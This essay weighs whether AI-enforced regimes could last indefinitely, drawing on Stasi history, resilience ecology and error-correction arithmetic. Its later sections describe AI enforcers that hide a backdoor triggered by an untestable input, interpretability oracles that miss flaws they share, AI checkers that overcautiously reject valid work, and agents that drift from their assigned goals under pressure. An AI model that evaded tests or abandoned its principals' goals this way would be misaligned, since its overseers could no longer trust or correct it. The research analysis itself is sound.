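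In January 1983 Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister for state security, ordered his departments to stop adding staff. He cited the country's economic problems and said that having so many employees was itself a security risk. Growth slowed but did not stop until 1987.

The East German regime lost power within months of the mass protests of autumn 1989, although the Stasi was far larger than it had been in the 1950s. This suggests that the extra staff did little to keep the regime in power, but it might have fallen sooner without them. The Soviet Union's decision not to send troops also mattered a great deal, and spying on East Germans could not have changed that decision.

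China's present spending is harder to assess. The central government's 2026 budget includes 258 billion yuan for public security, the news agency INP reports. That is about 180 yuan per person, and less than a seventh of the defence budget. But *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances*, from the German research institute MERICS, warns that such figures leave out local budgets, which pay for much of the country's policing. *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the 2025 budget report gave no national breakdown either.

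MERICS judges that China's public finances are more strained than they look. The central government's figures don't show that security spending is the cause, since the government expects to pay more than three times as much in interest on its debts as it does for security.

A count of Stasi employees and a partial Chinese budget aren't enough to establish which system costs more, or what the latest increase in spending achieved. The best evidence on the second question comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that facial-recognition AI made unrest in China less likely. More spending still seems to have brought some return, at least in the years they studied.

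### Does total control cost ever more?

Applied to a regime that wants to last forever, the skeptic's argument is:

1. The easiest threats to find are the first to go, so each remaining threat is rarer or better hidden and costs more to remove.
2. The regime must also control the people or machines that do the controlling.
3. Its resources are limited, so it will have to stop while some risk remains.
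4. Over a long enough period, the remaining risk will end the regime.

Supervising the watchers raises the cost of control less than it may seem to. If every ten watchers need one supervisor, every ten supervisors need one inspector, and so on, the extra layers add only about 11 percent to the original number of watchers. The difficulty is at the top, where either somebody has to go unwatched or the most senior controllers have to watch one another.

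The first premise matters much more. Suppose a regime starts with a 2 percent chance of falling each year, like the monarchies in Geddes and colleagues' data, and that halving this risk and keeping it halved costs 1 percent of the country's yearly output. Then n halvings cost n percent of output if each costs the same, but 2ⁿ − 1 percent if each costs twice as much as the one before.

| Number of halvings | Chance of falling each year | Yearly cost if each halving costs the same | Yearly cost if each costs twice the last |
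|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% of output | 1% of output |
| 6 | 1 in 3,200 | 6% | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 51,000 | 10% | 10 times output |
| 15 | 1 in 1.6 million | 15% | 330 times output |

Halving its risk of collapse 15 times would give the regime a slightly better than even chance of lasting a million years. If each halving costs the same, all 15 would cost 15 percent of the country's output. If the cost doubles each time, six halvings would cost 63 percent of output, and the regime couldn't afford a seventh. Those six would give it an even chance of lasting about 2,200 years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

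Real risks could follow either pattern. Suppose a regime keeps copies of its AI systems in separate places, and a disaster has an even chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. Each extra copy costs the same and halves the chance of losing them all. But if a single software flaw could disable every copy, more copies would not protect against it. Hunting conspirators is more likely to follow the doubling pattern, because those who escape the first searches are the most careful. Reducing false alarms is also more likely to follow it if each new test repeats the mistakes of the last.

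### If AI makes control cheap

Those who think a regime could be made permanently stable can reply that AI will cut the cost of control by orders of magnitude. The Stasi needed people to listen to telephone calls and read letters, whereas one AI system could monitor thousands of people at once. Rome's army became so expensive partly because soldiers demanded a pay rise from each new emperor, which AI soldiers would not do.

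Even if the cost of each halving doubles, a large enough price cut could make control affordable. If AI made control a thousand times cheaper, 15 halvings would cost about 33 percent of output instead of 330 times output. If AI made it only a hundred times cheaper, they would still cost more than three times output. If each halving cost four times as much as the one before, the total would be about 3,600 times output even after a thousandfold cut. The defender therefore needs to know both how quickly the cost rises and how far AI would lower the starting price.

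Tainter accepts that an invention or a new source of energy can raise the returns on complexity, but he expects them to fall again. A regime would need high returns only until it had reduced its risks far enough. AI might raise returns, but it might also make conspiracies easier to organise or hide. The regime would gain most if it could keep the best AI systems for itself.

A very rich regime could pay more for control. If output grew a thousandfold and the cost of control stayed the same, control would take up a thousandth of its former share of output. That much growth would take about 350 years at 2 percent a year. But a richer country might have more people, machines and territory to guard, and if AI systems did most of the work, the regime would have to watch them too. The cost of control might therefore grow along with the economy.

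Tainter points out that competing states have to match one another's military spending even when it makes none of them safer. A world government would avoid this expense because it would have no rivals. But Tainter also argues that a society can collapse completely only if no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. A world government would have no such neighbour, so if its system of control failed, order might break down everywhere at once.

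Cheap components can also form a system that nobody understands. A thousand AI systems make about 500,000 pairs that might affect each other, and ten thousand make about 50 million, a hundred times as many. Many of those pairs would never affect each other, but someone has to find out which ones do. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Tainter cites, argued in 1984 that more complicated links between a technology's parts make catastrophic accidents more likely, especially when the parts are tightly connected. Lower prices could make this problem worse by encouraging the regime to add more systems.

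The regime could have other AI systems keep track of the whole network, though it would then need a way to check their work. It could also watch only for the few threats that Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution must prevent. That would require a much simpler system than monitoring every conversation.

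## Rigidity, adaptation and unforeseen shocks

Even a regime that can sustain very tight control may be worse off for it if the control makes the country less able to cope with unforeseen events. Skeptics who argue this borrow heavily from ecology, because ecologists have seen carefully managed forests, fisheries and rivers hold steady for years and then change suddenly.

The ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience, which researchers had tended to confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is its ability to absorb disturbances and still persist. The permanence thesis is about persistence, so in Holling's terms a permanently stable regime would be extremely resilient.

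Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the conifer forests of eastern Canada. In most years budworms are very rare, and balsam fir gradually crowds out spruce and birch. When the firs are mature and several unusually dry years come in a row, the insects multiply too fast for their natural enemies to control and destroy much of the fir. Spruce and birch suffer less and then have room to grow, while young firs come up among them. When Holling wrote, this had happened six times since the early 1700s. The forest is very unstable, but without the outbreaks the fir would drive out the other trees.

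Fish numbers in the Great Lakes, by contrast, varied little because the lakes buffered the fish from the weather, but people disrupted them easily. Holling warned that managers who aim for a constant maximum catch may change a system so much that it collapses after a rare event it could once have absorbed.

He pictured such a system as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side, and its changing state as a path across the inside. Stability depends on the slopes around the bottom, while resilience depends on how wide the bowl is and how high the lowest point of the cut lies. A manager who steepens the slopes, so that the system settles faster, could also deepen the cut or fill it in. The definitions allow a system to be both stable and resilient, so the skeptic needs evidence that political control usually deepens the cut.

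### Rigidity traps

Holling later proposed that ecosystems and societies tend to pass through an adaptive cycle of growth, consolidation, collapse and reorganisation. During consolidation a system accumulates resources and tightens the links between its parts, which makes it efficient but less flexible. A system that gets stuck in this phase is in a rigidity trap, so tightly connected and controlled that it resists small shocks but cannot adapt to large or new ones.

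Carpenter and Brock (2008), in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, built a formal model of how control affects adaptive capacity, a system's ability to adjust to changing internal demands and external pressures. In the model, too much control erodes adaptive capacity and so raises the risk of a catastrophic breakdown. Too little control is also harmful because it leaves a society in a poverty trap, where people are too loosely connected to gather the ideas and resources that a problem requires.

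A defender can answer that a clever regime would choose a level of control between the two traps. That may be hard for a regime that wants to last forever, because any remaining risk of revolt is a reason to tighten control a little more. Carpenter and Brock offer their model as a building block for more detailed models of particular regions, and a dictator couldn't use it to work out where too much control begins.

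Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006), in *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, compared the adaptive cycle with four episodes in Zimbabwe and Australia and found that it did only moderately well. In one, a 1991–92 drought forced ranchers in south-eastern Zimbabwe to get rid of cattle that they could not afford to replace. The district switched successfully from cattle to wildlife, although according to the adaptive cycle the ranchers should have been at their least flexible after decades of cattle ranching. Some had been trying out wildlife ranching and tourism long before the drought, and a 1975 law had given landowners control of the wildlife on their land.

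The four cases generally showed neither the fixed sequence of phases nor the loss of resilience before a collapse that the theory implies. The reasons for each collapse were clear in hindsight. Abel and colleagues warn that historical studies like theirs can't disprove hypotheses in the conventional way, and that they themselves relied partly on judgment and intuition.

Other research gives the skeptic more support. Schoon, Fabricius and colleagues conclude from long-term case studies that rigidity can build up slowly in a society's infrastructure and end in a fairly rapid transformation. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes societies that had no democratic way to review and revise their policies and that collapsed until people had only their families to rely on. Neither observation gives the rate at which rigid regimes fall or compares them with flexible ones.

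The comparison between forests and governments is also loose, because a ruler who knows about the adaptive cycle can try to avoid its later phases and a forest cannot. But Abel and colleagues found that recovery often depended on resources from outside the damaged region, and this does carry over to governments. It is a problem for a world government, which would have no outside resources to draw on.

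### Robust yet fragile

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle gave a more general reason to expect hidden weaknesses. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998), they studied systems that evolution or engineers have tuned to perform well despite particular kinds of uncertainty. Such systems are robust to the disturbances they were designed for but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the two traits as inseparable, with the fragility resulting from good design.

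For example, a forester might have 100 acres and enough firebreaks to divide them into eleven blocks. If 99 percent of lightning strikes hit the eastern half, her best plan is to divide that half into ten blocks of 5 acres and leave the western half whole. An average fire then burns about 5.5 acres, compared with about 9 if all eleven blocks were the same size. But if the weather changes and half the strikes hit the west, the average fire burns 27.5 acres, while the evenly divided forest would still lose about 9.

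Many dictators have made a similar trade. Saddam Hussein protected himself from coups by keeping several armed forces that watched one another and had trouble working together. No coup removed him in 24 years as president, but the same arrangement weakened Iraq's defence against the American-led invasion of 2003. (He would almost certainly have lost that war with a better army too.)

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that doubling the amount of control halves the yearly risk from familiar threats but doubles the risk from unfamiliar ones. If the two risks start at a and b, then multiplying control by c gives a total hazard of

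a/c + bc

which is lowest when c is √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). The table uses a familiar risk of 2 percent and an unfamiliar risk of 1 in 100,000:

| Amount of control | Familiar threats | Unfamiliar threats | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.001% | 2.001% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| 45 | 0.044% | 0.045% | 0.089% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 1% | 1.002% |

At best, this regime has an even chance of lasting about 775 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk from unfamiliar shocks would have to start at about 6 in a trillion.

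The result depends on the assumption that every precaution against one kind of threat increases the other kind. But many precautions, such as a store of fuel or a spare data centre, help a regime whatever goes wrong, and defenders of the permanence thesis rely on these. The skeptic's case is stronger for surveillance, censorship and divided armies, which protect a ruler from his own people and may do nothing against other threats.

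### Does calm store up trouble?

In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), an essay on the uprisings in the Arab world, Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth argued that suppressing small disturbances makes a complex system fragile while hiding every sign of danger. Putting out every small forest fire, for example, lets dead wood accumulate until a fire starts that nobody can put out. They compared American support for Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt to the implicit promise to rescue banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, they argued, years of apparent calm encouraged reckless behaviour and ended in disaster.

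The ecologist Stephen Carpenter similarly told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015) that when people suppress variability, it "doesn't go away, it just goes somewhere else". He gives the example of river levees, which stop routine floods, so people build towns on the old floodplain. The flood that eventually gets past the levees then does far more damage than the earlier ones did.

Dead wood builds up in the forest, and houses build up on the floodplain. In politics, the best candidate for a similar buildup is the hidden discontent that Kuran describes. A regime that suppresses protest without removing its causes may well be letting this discontent grow. But a ruler whose subjects sincerely approved of him would face no hidden discontent, and one with perfectly loyal AI enforcers might not care how much it grew.

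Taleb and Blyth published their essay after Mubarak had fallen, so Egypt can't count as a successful prediction. The Persian Gulf monarchies also suppressed dissent, and all of them survived the same wave of uprisings, though Bahrain's needed help from Saudi troops. North Korea has tolerated almost no open opposition since 1948, and the Kim family still rules it. If defenders of the theory reply that these regimes will fall eventually, and that continued calm only means more trouble is accumulating, then no amount of calm could count against the theory, while any fall would confirm it. To predict anything, the theory would have to include how fast the pressure builds and how much a regime can bear.

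A fair test would check whether regimes that allow frequent small disturbances survive longer than regimes that don't. The crude evidence is mixed. Democracies let voters remove governments every few years, and some have kept the same constitution for a very long time. Military regimes also have frequent upheavals, but they fail about six times as often as monarchies. Disturbances seem to help only where institutions can absorb them.

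### Slow recovery as a warning

Researchers have looked for signs of fragility that appear before a collapse. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a threshold. Suppose a bad harvest interrupts building work in two societies. The first makes up 60 percent of the remaining shortfall each year, so only about 6 percent is left after three years. The second makes up 10 percent of the remaining shortfall each year, so about 73 percent is left, and another bad harvest may come before it has recovered. In the second society, stability and resilience have declined together, unlike in the budworm forest.

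Marten Scheffer, Tim Kohler and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Tree rings in surviving timber show the year people felled it, giving a yearly record of construction over several centuries. The researchers found signs of slowing recovery before major transformations in which people abandoned old settlements and ways of life. Archaeologists have also found evidence of growing violence as these transformations approached.

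Kohler takes a similar view of the ancient states whose lifespans he and Scheffer studied later. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), he describes droughts and other catastrophes as triggers whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society. Tim Lenton, another member of the team, adds that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Their survival gives little reason to expect that a regime whose purpose is to stay the same could do so too.

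The Pueblo record covers only a few transformations in one region, so it can't establish how often recovery slows without a collapse following. A ruler would want to know that before acting on the warning. A very controlled society would also have fewer disturbances to measure recovery from. If nobody ever protests, officials can't observe whether the country is taking longer to settle down after protests. The regime would have to create small disturbances on purpose or trust its simulations.

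### Black swans, asteroids and aliens

Taleb's definition of a black swan in *The Black Swan* (2007) has three parts. The event lies outside what people expected, because nothing in their past pointed convincingly to it; it has an extreme impact; and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. The first part depends on the observer. A farmer's decision to slaughter a turkey surprises the turkey but not the farmer. So a disaster is not always a black swan, although people often use the term that way. An asteroid impact would not be one for a government with telescopes and a good estimate of the risk.

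The defenders' case is strongest for natural catastrophes. An AI civilisation could rely on the scattered copies and stored energy that Finnveden and colleagues describe in their report for Forethought, and pandemics would not affect its machines. The nearest equivalent would be a computer virus that arose by accident, but biological viruses evolve through copying errors, which digital error correction can almost eliminate. An asteroid big enough to melt the Earth's surface could destroy even scattered copies, but such impacts are far rarer than the one that killed the dinosaurs, and future technology could probably detect and deflect asteroids.

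Holling partly supports Finnveden and colleagues. He thought that a manager who valued resilience would not need to predict the future precisely, only to build systems that could absorb whatever happened. Scattered copies and stored energy fit that description. But Holling also recommended variety, and they would have a regime reduce it by regularly resetting its AI systems to a well-tested state. Resets would make it harder for a harmful program to evolve, but would also leave the regime with many similar systems, which might all fail for the same unforeseen reason.

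Holling describes an experiment that suggests a remedy. Predatory mites and the mites they ate lived together in small enclosures. Their numbers swung more and more widely when they could move freely, but both kinds persisted when barriers slowed them, because survivors from one patch could recolonise another where the mites had died out. A regime could similarly divide itself into parts with little contact, perhaps around different stars. Forethought suggests that such parts could carry a preserved procedure for settling any differences when they met, though this would work only if every part still followed it.

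Social surprises include revolts, new religions and inventions that change who has power. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to have enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone capable of serious harm. They accept that it would make mistakes, but think it would usually notice them and adapt. This argument is less convincing than their answer to natural catastrophes, because conspirators, unlike asteroids, look for gaps in a regime's defences, and a new idea may spread among people whom nobody had thought dangerous.

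Outside powers are the hardest threat to rule out. Even a world government might eventually meet a stronger alien civilisation. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson concludes that "forever" is not at issue, because any power that came to dominate the Earth would still have to compete in roughly a billion years with "grabby" aliens, meaning civilisations that expand through space and take it over.

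This is a good objection to a regime that lasts for trillions of years, and Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens for the same reason. It is a weak objection to one that lasts a million years. If the time until contact were random with an average of a billion years, the chance of contact in the first million would be about 0.1 percent. Even if contact came that early, the regime would probably have had hundreds of thousands of years to arm itself.

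### Correcting errors

Another skeptical argument concerns mistakes rather than shocks. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people should ask less about who ought to rule and more about how to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. The physicist David Deutsch developed a related idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) about "static societies", which preserve themselves by suppressing their members' ability to criticise and create. Since no society can foresee all its problems, he expected every static society to eventually meet one it lacked the knowledge to solve.

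Put as an argument against permanent regimes, this becomes:

1. A regime that lasts long enough will make serious mistakes that nobody foresaw.
2. Finding and correcting such mistakes requires the freedom to criticise whatever caused them.
3. A regime that wants to be permanent must forbid criticism of its rulers or its basic aims.
4. Sooner or later it will therefore fail to correct a mistake that destroys it.

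Goldstein and Salib defend democracy on similar grounds. Voters can remove whoever is in charge when they see that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Losers accept the result because they may win next time, so every policy remains provisional. Democracies can also change their own rules, for example through constitutional amendments. Goldstein and Salib expect all this to matter more in the far future, because people will be less certain which policies are right and long-lived dictators could keep bad ones in place for longer.

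Their argument shows why people would be better off in a system that corrects its errors, but it doesn't show that a system without such correction will fall. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly transform China's farming and industry. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and turned on others who had shared Peng's doubts. The famine caused by the campaign continued into 1961 and killed tens of millions of people, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

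A mistake can thus be catastrophic for a population without ending the regime, particularly if the regime doesn't depend on the people it harms. The first premise implies that the regime will make many mistakes, but the conclusion follows only if at least one of them harms the rulers or their machines.

A regime that avoids criticism can also lose out to competitors. Goldstein and Salib compare a moral visionary who retreats to the desert, and may die there with his ideas, with an evangelist who spreads his ideas but risks hearing a better argument. Isolation hurts the visionary because others carry on without him, but a dominant institution that refused to listen would have no competitors to overtake it. Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution has ever been that dominant and that democracies have elections, rights and divided powers to prevent it. This is a reason to doubt that such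 a regime will arise, but if one did, those safeguards would already have failed.

### Fixed ends and flexible means

Defenders can also reject the third premise. A regime might fix its goals and still allow unlimited criticism of how it pursues them. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to keep learning facts and revising their methods while the goal stays constant. A regime could assign thousands of AI critics to look for flaws in its farm policy without allowing any of them to question who rules.

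After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Chinese Communist Party researchers spent years studying what had gone wrong. They blamed a stagnant economy, rigid doctrine, privileged and elderly officials, the cost of competing with the United States, and Gorbachev's reforms, among other causes. The Party changed a good deal in response to problems like these, but it kept its monopoly on power. It continued its market reforms, required most officials to retire at fixed ages, retrained many of them, and from the early 2000s admitted private business owners as members.

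This is good evidence that an authoritarian regime can learn from another's failure. By 2026 the Party had ruled China for 77 years, slightly longer than communists had ruled Russia. But the Soviet collapse could be interpreted in different ways. Xi Jinping reportedly told officials in December 2012 that the Soviet party had fallen because its ideals and convictions had wavered, and that nobody was man enough to resist. A leader who believes this will tighten doctrine, whereas one who blamed rigid doctrine for the collapse would loosen it. Party members could not openly argue that Xi had drawn the wrong lesson, because that would have meant criticising the ruler.

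The boundary between means and ends is hard to enforce for the same reason. Suppose a regime's founders forbid any change to the design of its AI enforcers, and engineers later discover a dangerous flaw in that design. The engineers can't recommend a repair without challenging a rule the founders meant to be permanent. Forethought suggests that an institution afraid of changing its values could build simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments and keep everyone else from encountering them. Such a filter might also block the argument that revealed the flaw.

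A regime can reduce this problem by making fewer of its commitments permanent. A party whose only fixed aim is to stay in power can change almost any policy, so it can correct almost any mistake that threatens it. The Chinese Communist Party came close to this when it dropped class struggle and let capitalists join. It stayed in power by giving up much of what it had originally wanted power for, so its survival is poor evidence that a detailed set of values could last as long.

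## Drift and error in AI enforcers

A party whose only fixed aim is to stay in power still needs soldiers and police who will act on that aim. Ceaușescu's soldiers stopped doing so within days. Defenders of the permanence thesis expect AI enforcers to be more reliable, and many of their replies to skeptics depend on it. A skeptic can argue that the enforcers would go wrong too:

1. AI enforcers have to keep learning, because the world they police keeps changing.
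2. What they learn will sometimes change what they aim at.
3. No system of checks will catch every such change.
4. Over a long enough period, the enforcers will therefore stop serving the regime.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues accept that the second premise may be true and reply mainly to the third. They argue that an institution could stay on course even if some of its AI systems drifted, as long as others noticed in time.

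### How an enforcer's aims can change

People's values change when they are hungry, when they grow old, when others put pressure on them and when they hear new arguments. AI systems don't go hungry or grow old, but an AI enforcer could still change in four ways:

- Its data can become corrupted. A hardware fault might alter part of the file that stores its instructions.
- Learning can shift its goals. An enforcer whose job is to prevent rebellion might learn that rebels meet in private, and come to treat privacy itself as the offence.
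- The meaning of its concepts can change. An order to protect "citizens" becomes unclear once some citizens are digital copies of others, even if the enforcer is as eager to obey as ever.
- Selection can change which enforcers are most common. If the regime makes extra copies of whichever enforcers arrest the most people, over-eager ones will multiply, even if no single enforcer ever changes.

Selection can work quickly. If one enforcer in a million were over-eager, and the over-eager ones left 10 percent more copies than the rest every year, they would make up half the force after about 145 years.

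### What digital error correction can fix

Digital error correction uses extra information to detect and repair damaged data. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, for each bit, use the value that most of them share. Suppose a regime stores its enforcers' original design in 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping each year. With a single copy, about 43 percent of the bits would be wrong after a million years, which is close to random noise. If the regime kept nine copies and compared and repaired them every year, the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years would be about 1 in 800 million.

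A computer can protect calculations in the same way by repeating each step on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues explain that the hardware this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

These results assume that errors are independent, so the copies have to be far apart.

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data accurately and runs its programs as written, but it can't prevent a program that runs perfectly from learning the wrong lesson. The enforcer that came to treat privacy as an offence has no damaged bits, so error correction would preserve its new aim as faithfully as the old one. Error correction also can't determine who counts as a citizen or stop the regime from copying the wrong enforcers.

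Engineers could protect an AI system's goals from drift much better if they could keep them in a separate file that learning never changed. Finnveden and colleagues think this may be possible, but they point out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, there is no separate file to protect. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AI systems will store their goals separately. Even if they did, the file would have to contain words like "citizen" and "rebellion", whose meaning could still shift.

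### Lasting without staying the same

Hanson objects more broadly that something can be immortal without keeping the same values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations need never die, but their aims often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet Hanson observes that it "consistently rots". A thirty-year-old program may be unchanged in every bit and still fail, because the computers and other programs around it have changed. Programmers can patch it, but each patch tends to make the next one harder.

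A defender can reply that a regime could store the original program together with a simulation of the computer it ran on. The program would then work exactly as it always had, but it would contain information only about the founders' world. The regime could use it to find out what the founders would have thought, but the program couldn't recognise a weapon invented later unless it was able to learn.

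A related doubt is that AI might make some values more persistent without allowing any group to keep the same form and share of power for a very long time. A group that held back innovation to preserve itself might speed up its own decay and that of the society around it. This doubt doesn't apply to MacAskill's version of the thesis, which is about values rather than organisations.

Human evolution could also destabilize a regime. A million years is about 40,000 human generations, and as long as mutation and selection continue, inherited traits that help people have children under the regime will spread. Some of those traits might also help people resist it. If one person in a thousand has a trait, and carriers have 1 percent more children than everyone else, the trait would reach half the population in about 700 generations, or 17,000 years. The rulers would evolve too. A dictator who founds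 a dynasty can't fix his descendants' characters, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes and the children of exceptional people tend to be less exceptional.

Reproduction with variation is a serious problem for a hereditary dynasty, but AI enforcers need not vary, because the regime can make every new one from the same error-corrected original. Its human subjects would continue to evolve, but this would endanger the regime only if they became able to defeat its machines. Evolution might make them more obedient if the regime killed rebels before they had children.

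Enforcers copied from the same original would still diverge through experience. If the regime then copied its most successful veterans, it would reintroduce selection. To avoid that, it would have to keep copying the original, even when an experienced enforcer was better at the job.

### Resets and fresh supervisors

A regime could regularly reset its enforcers to a well-tested state. Suppose each enforcer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting on any given day. The table shows how many out of a million would have drifted just before a reset.

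| Time between resets | Enforcers that have drifted |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 |
| 30 days | About 3,000 |
| 1 year | About 36,000 |
| 10 years | About 306,000 |

Daily resets would keep the number very low, but a detective who forgets everything each night can't investigate a conspiracy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequent resets only for jobs that don't require long experience. For other jobs, fresh copies would supervise the experienced ones. In research, for example, a system might study a topic for years, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisors might not be able to tell whether every decision was right, but they could block catastrophic ones.

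A regime might reset an enforcer to limit drift, then give it notes on its earlier work to preserve continuity. Experiments with language-model agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, suggest that such notes can themselves cause drift. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored memories of preferences such as impatience or thrift, then set them professional tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The models chose worse tool settings 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the memories were neutral. Neither special instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

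Notes can also change as an agent rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can distort the strength of a stored preference, because each summary loses some detail. An enforcer's note that someone might be dangerous could become a note that the person is dangerous.

Supervisors can make mistakes too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI checkers that reject work that already meets the overall goal, because they give too much weight to their own task, which is to approve only answers that are beyond doubt. A supervisor like this would be unlikely to miss a rebellion, but it might reset loyal enforcers so often that nothing got done.

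The regime could also test its enforcers in simulated crises, but a disloyal enforcer might pass every test if it could recognise a situation that the testers were unable to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a very large number made by multiplying two primes, which are practically impossible to find but easy to check. An enforcer could behave perfectly until someone showed it the right pair, and testers who didn't know the pair could never trigger the bad behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an enforcer closely whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, and using tools that read its internal computations.

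Such tools may miss flaws that they share with the system they inspect. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about the internal activity of another model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models that had artificial fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to overlook the fixation of the model it was built from but detected the other model's. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern.

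If a regime uses fresh copies of its original AI to supervise its enforcers, and the original has a flaw, the copies may be the worst possible judges of whether an enforcer has it too. Supervisors with a different design would be more likely to notice the flaw, but the regime would then have to make sure that they were loyal as well.

### A jury of 101 copies

Important decisions could go to a vote among AI judges. Suppose 101 judges each make the wrong decision 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are wrong on the same case is about 1 in 10⁷³, which is low enough to ignore for as long as any regime could exist. Even three judges would reduce the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400.

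The result changes completely if some mistakes have a common cause. In the table, each judge is still wrong 1 percent of the time.

| Share of each judge's errors that come from a common flaw | 3 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong 0.03% of the time | Practically never wrong |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If a tenth of the errors come from a common flaw, the jury of 101 is wrong in one case out of a thousand, and adding a million more judges wouldn't help. A regime that put one major decision to this jury every year would get about a thousand wrong decisions in a million years. Most might do little harm, but if one in a thousand of them were fatal, the regime's chance of surviving that long would be 37 percent.

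Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only to correct drift that is effectively random. To make the judges less alike, they suggest giving each one the evidence and arguments in a different order, then letting the judges discuss the case. This should expose a decision that depends on the order in which judges heard the case, but it would not expose a mistake that every copy makes regardless of how the facts are presented.

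The regime could also use judges with different designs, but separately built systems can still share a bias if they learned from similar data, as ChatGPT and Claude did in the study of Chinese state media. Judges different enough to make independent mistakes may also disagree about what the founders wanted.

### Who decides what counts as drift

An enforcer that never changed its mind would be useless in a changing world, so the regime needs a way to distinguish drift from a reasonable response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs of drift:

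- The enforcer's wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy, after hearing a short and accurate summary of what the enforcer wants, is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The enforcer's judgment depends on something that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The test that relies on a less-informed copy gives a lot of power to whoever writes the summary. Suppose a state had preserved a judge's mind in 1700, along with a rule against deliberately infecting children. Officials now want to vaccinate every child with a weakened virus. If they tell the judge only that, the judge will probably conclude that the plan breaks the rule. If they add, also accurately, that the virus is too weak to make most children ill and will protect them from a deadly disease, the judge may well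 approve.

Finnveden and colleagues would let copies of the judge help decide what the summaries should include. They expect this to remove a lot of the arbitrariness, but acknowledge that it might not remove all of it.

They also suggest that a regime with complicated goals should have one central source interpret them. Other AI systems would only have to follow its judgment and consult it when unsure. This would stop enforcers from developing rival interpretations, but any mistake the source made would spread to all of them. The regime could instead appoint several interpreters and have them settle their disagreements before anyone acted, but it would then be relying on a jury again.

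The problem is harder if the founder is still alive. A dictator who stored a copy of his mind when he took power might disagree with it 500 years later. Enforcers that obeyed the copy would then treat the dictator as having drifted.

Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI systems to guard a goal better than copies of human minds would, because human values drift easily and a copy of a dictator might want power for itself.

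### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep pursuing the goals people give them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments in a simulated company. Each agent's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, it then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal than in a run without this pressure.

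When the instructions only told the agent to maximise profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so pressure moved more than half of the budget. When the goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding sentences that told the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other goal almost eliminated the drift. Pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how higher profits would help pension funds.

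In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained almost perfectly on course after 64. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored above 0.9 for drift when put under pressure with the simpler instructions to maximise profit. The same model could rank among the agents that drifted least or most, depending on the task and the wording of its instructions.

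The agents were more likely to keep investments they should have sold than to make new ones they should have avoided. To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues filled the early part of the record with a single repeated symbol. This caused little drift, so the record's length alone did not explain it. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

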